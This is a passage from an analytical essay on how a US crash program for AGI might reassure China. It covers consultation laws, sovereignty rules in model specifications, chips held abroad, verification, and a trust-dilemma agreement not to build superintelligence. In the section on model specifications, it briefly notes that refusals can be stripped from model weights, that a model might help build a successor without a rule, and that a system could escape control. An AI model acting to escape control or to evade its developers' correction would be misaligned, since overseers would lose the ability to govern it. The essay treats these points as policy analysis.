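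A law would be harder to reverse. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state, but the law's reach would depend on its wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Presidents have also interpreted existing limits on their use of force narrowly. Government lawyers argued that the American air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 fell outside those limits, and the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. A Chinese analyst who knew this history would probably not find a consultation law very reassuring.

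Secrecy weakens such laws further. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can restrict notice of a covert operation to congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight. The defense secretary can also withhold some details of the most secret weapons programs from most of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest tightening both rules for AI, but they warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

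Appointing people with a record of opposing aggressive wars would be quicker, but it would give rivals evidence about the current leaders and almost none about their successors.

### Sovereignty rules inside AI systems

A model specification describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States could use one to require its models to respect other countries' sovereignty, in line with promises it has already made in the United Nations Charter. If the rule worked perfectly, the models would refuse to help violate a rival's sovereignty even if the president ordered them to. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for measures like this, which remove the option of breaking a promise.

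No developer can make an AI model refuse reliably, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. The government the rule was meant to restrain would probably have the weights. A rival would need to know that the models it had seen obeyed the rule, that nobody had altered them since, and that there were no hidden models without it.

A rule could also fail without anyone breaking it. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that human engineers used in weapons, or help build a successor that did not have the rule. In theory, each model could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the rule. But developers want to be able to correct a model's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and a rule that nobody could remove would limit that ability. A government could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

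The meaning of "sovereignty" would also be disputed. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so a model that helped defend the island would violate Chinese sovereignty by Beijing's definition but might not by Washington's. A rule that didn't settle whether this counts as a violation would not reassure China about the dispute most likely to lead to war.

### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal for a penalty is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States committed aggression against another state. The chips could stay there indefinitely because they would remain in use. With a cash deposit, an aggressive government could wait until it got the money back and then attack.

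The arrangement would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would lose valuable chips if it broke its word. That loss might not matter much if the government could run its military AI on domestic chips. The United States might also be able to retake the chips held abroad by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time to keep them.

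This plan would be hard to combine with a crash program. The program's security staff would want its best chips inside guarded American sites, but the penalty works only if chips the program badly needs are abroad. Foreign hosting would also give spies another place to look for model weights. Patell and Guest describe the idea as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such a loss of control today.

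A state could show restraint by building weapons that can fire only in certain conditions. A missile that switched off over a rival's territory would be easier to trust than one that had to determine whether its owner was under attack, because it would need to detect only its own location. But either kind would do little to reassure a rival unless it made up a large share of the arsenal, because unrestricted missiles could otherwise do the same job.

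### Verification

Nearly all these measures depend on verification, because rivals have little reason to believe a promise they cannot check. Inspections or devices built into chips could help check known sites, but would be less useful for proving that no secret project existed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the most flexible devices for enforcing limits through AI hardware might take several years to develop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a state AGI project have its own team working on verification, so that the tools are available if its leaders decide to negotiate.

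A government can end verification by expelling the inspectors or disabling the devices. Doing so would at least warn the rival, unlike quietly abandoning a promise. The warning's usefulness would depend on whether the rival still had time to respond.

### Shared control, shared benefits and regular contact

A government could also give rivals a reason to want its program to succeed. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that American and Chinese companies might develop some AI together or exchange technology. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. A steady supply of new medicines would therefore work better than one large payment, because China would lose future benefits if it attacked the program. Supplying them would also show that the United States was willing to share some benefits, though it could stop once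 it no longer needed China's cooperation.

Shared control would be stronger evidence, since partners with a real vote could block an attack. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing a little if America's allies seemed likely to moderate its behavior. It would have the opposite effect if Beijing thought the allies had joined to contain China. Partners could also lose their influence if the United States kept a copy of the model and enough chips to continue alone.

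The US-China incident channel agreed in September 2026 would prove less than any of these measures, but regular contact could help address the risk that intentions change. A promise that successive governments repeat is better evidence than one a single president made years ago. Diplomats could also find out whether the rival believed the promise. Without that contact, a government might not learn that it had failed to reassure its rival until an attack began.

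Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a project's leaders should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, and that the plan should be nonviolent, let adversaries keep their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and thinks the project should be willing to give up the goal of a decisive advantage if no such plan is possible. Most proposals for a crash program leave open what happens after AGI. Publishing a plan would address that, although the government could still change it later.

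Patell and Guest hope that several imperfect measures together would be enough. This could work for penalties, because they add up. In the earlier example, three separate penalties of 20 would reach the 60 needed to remove the gain from dominance. Rivals would learn nothing from sunk costs, however many a government incurred. But one decision could defeat several penalties at once, for example if a government that could seize its chips from the host country could also ignore foreign opinion.

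### Does reassurance concede too much?

Some Americans would object that the United States should not give up power to make its adversaries feel safer, particularly if China offered nothing in return. The usual reply is that restraint would benefit the United States itself. A war with China would do enormous damage to the United States even if it won, and Patell and Guest argue that keeping the ability to overpower China is not worth that risk. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

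The reply is convincing for promises about survival, because a country that does not intend to destroy China gives up little by ruling it out. It is weaker for broader promises. Once a rival knew that the United States could bind itself, it might threaten the program to get concessions on other matters, such as arms sales to Taiwan. Patell and Guest recognize this danger and want researchers to look for ways to limit such commitments to reasonable demands.

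Another difficulty is that the leaders who would have to promise restraint may not want to. Leaders who launched a crash program would probably expect the first state with AGI to gain an advantage, and in the exercises described by Predd and colleagues, that belief went with more aggressive advice. Rivals would need reassurance from these leaders most, but the leaders would think they had the most to lose by giving it.

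### Mueller's three strategies

Mueller classifies reassurance as one of three ways to discourage an attack. A government can protect its program so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten retaliation so that an attack looks too damaging to the attacker, or reassure its rival so that peace looks more attractive. The three affect different parts of a rival's decision, so a government would normally combine them.

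Protection does not depend on anyone believing a promise. Its main drawback is that the government pays in advance and has to cover many possible targets, since an attacker can choose the weakest. Mueller also counts striking a rival's forces before they can attack as protection. Such a strike could easily start the war that protection is meant to prevent.

Threats can cost less because the United States already maintains the forces to carry them out. They work best against large attacks, whose source would be obvious, and badly against sabotage that a rival expects to hide or that seems too minor to justify a war. A government can make a threat more believable by putting data centers near civilians, because an attack on the data centers would then be more likely to escalate. But this would endanger those civilians to protect the data centers, and the Harris brothers and the supporters of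 MAIM recommend the opposite.

Mueller thinks reassurance matters because even a clearly disastrous attack can seem reasonable to leaders who think peace will be worse. He cites Japan in 1941 and suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. However, he expects reassurance to work better on other countries than on China, at least for now. Reputations change slowly, and rivals pay more attention to actions than to words, so a government that promised restraint while racing to build AGI should expect them to discount the promise.

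The strategies can also work against each other. Sharing technology might reduce China's hostility while improving its ability to attack, and the forces that make a threat of retaliation believable could make China more afraid. Mueller therefore prefers measures that help with one aim without harming the others, such as spare capacity.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller turn this preference into a broader strategy called AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster whatever course the technology takes and to give leaders as many choices as possible afterward.

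In Patell and Guest's game, resilience raises how suspicious a rival can be before it attacks. If a war had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the program, the rival, B, would hold back until it saw a 40 percent chance of aggression (20 / (0.5 × 100)), compared with 20 percent if war were certain to stop it. The United States could raise this threshold without persuading anyone that its intentions were good.

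Rideout's weakness is that it reduces a rival's temptation to attack more than the fear behind that temptation. A rival with no useful way to attack might still be afraid, and could respond by building more nuclear weapons or by rushing its own AGI program with less attention to safety. Some methods of countering an adversary's AI might also alarm that adversary, just as missile defenses do.

Mazarr combines resilience with promises in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. This addresses a different fear from the one Patell and Guest discuss, because it would restrain a state that fears a program as well as the state running it. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He would add better intelligence about foreign AI and enough investment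 to keep the United States from falling far behind.

A government could not keep a mutual promise not to attack while carrying out the Harris brothers' crash program, which includes operations to delay China's progress. Chinese intelligence would probably notice which of the two it had chosen.

### An agreement not to build

Katzke and Futerman propose that states agree not to build superintelligence, which would remove the need for promises about how to use it. They think no realistic commitment could outweigh a state's interest in survival. Their agreement relies instead on each state preferring not to build superintelligence as long as it believes the others are not building it either.

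Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs like these:

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **The United States builds** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by building. If China builds, the United States does better by building too. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable outcomes, whereas only the race would be stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

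Katzke and Futerman see so little value in building AGI alone because even the country in the lead would face three dangers. Rivals might attack before it finished, and it might lose control of what it built. Even if neither happened, the few people who controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's institutions, which would make a coup much more likely.

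With these payoffs, verification would not have to be very good. The United States should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that China is doing the same (10q > 2q + (1 − q), so q > 1/9). But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If building alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes a study which found that the race could take that form.

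Katzke and Futerman's payoffs also understate how bad it might be to hold back alone. They assume that a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, yet they give the state that holds back alone 0, only slightly less than the 1 it would get in a race. If holding back alone were worth −50, the United States would have to be about 86 percent sure that China would also hold back. They could answer that a race would be nearly as disastrous. If a race were worth −40 to each side, the required confidence would fall to about 56 percent. Even then, verification would have to be much better than the original figures suggest.

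In their own example, a cautious government could still decide to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance that its system would escape control, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

Katzke and Futerman do not think the agreement would need strong enforcement, because the prospect of war would discourage cheating. If one party cheated anyway, the others would face a difficult choice between attacking its project, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued they should be willing to do, and starting their own. The agreement would give states fewer occasions to attack, but it would not remove the threat that made them want the agreement.

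A government that had already declared a crash program could still join such an agreement if it had planned for the possibility. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends rules that would stop a project when its risks became too great, emergency powers for technical staff as well as leaders, and a board with legal authority to refuse permission to train new models. These measures are mainly for safety, but they would make it easier to stop the program as part of a deal. A project whose funding and public support depended on beating China would be much harder to stop.

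Larsen, Dean and colleagues' *AI 2040* proposes a delay instead of a permanent ban. In its scenario, superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction". Because no state would have a decisive lead, none would have to trust another's promise not to use one. The builder would have to give up both the secrecy and the lead that most supporters of a crash program want.
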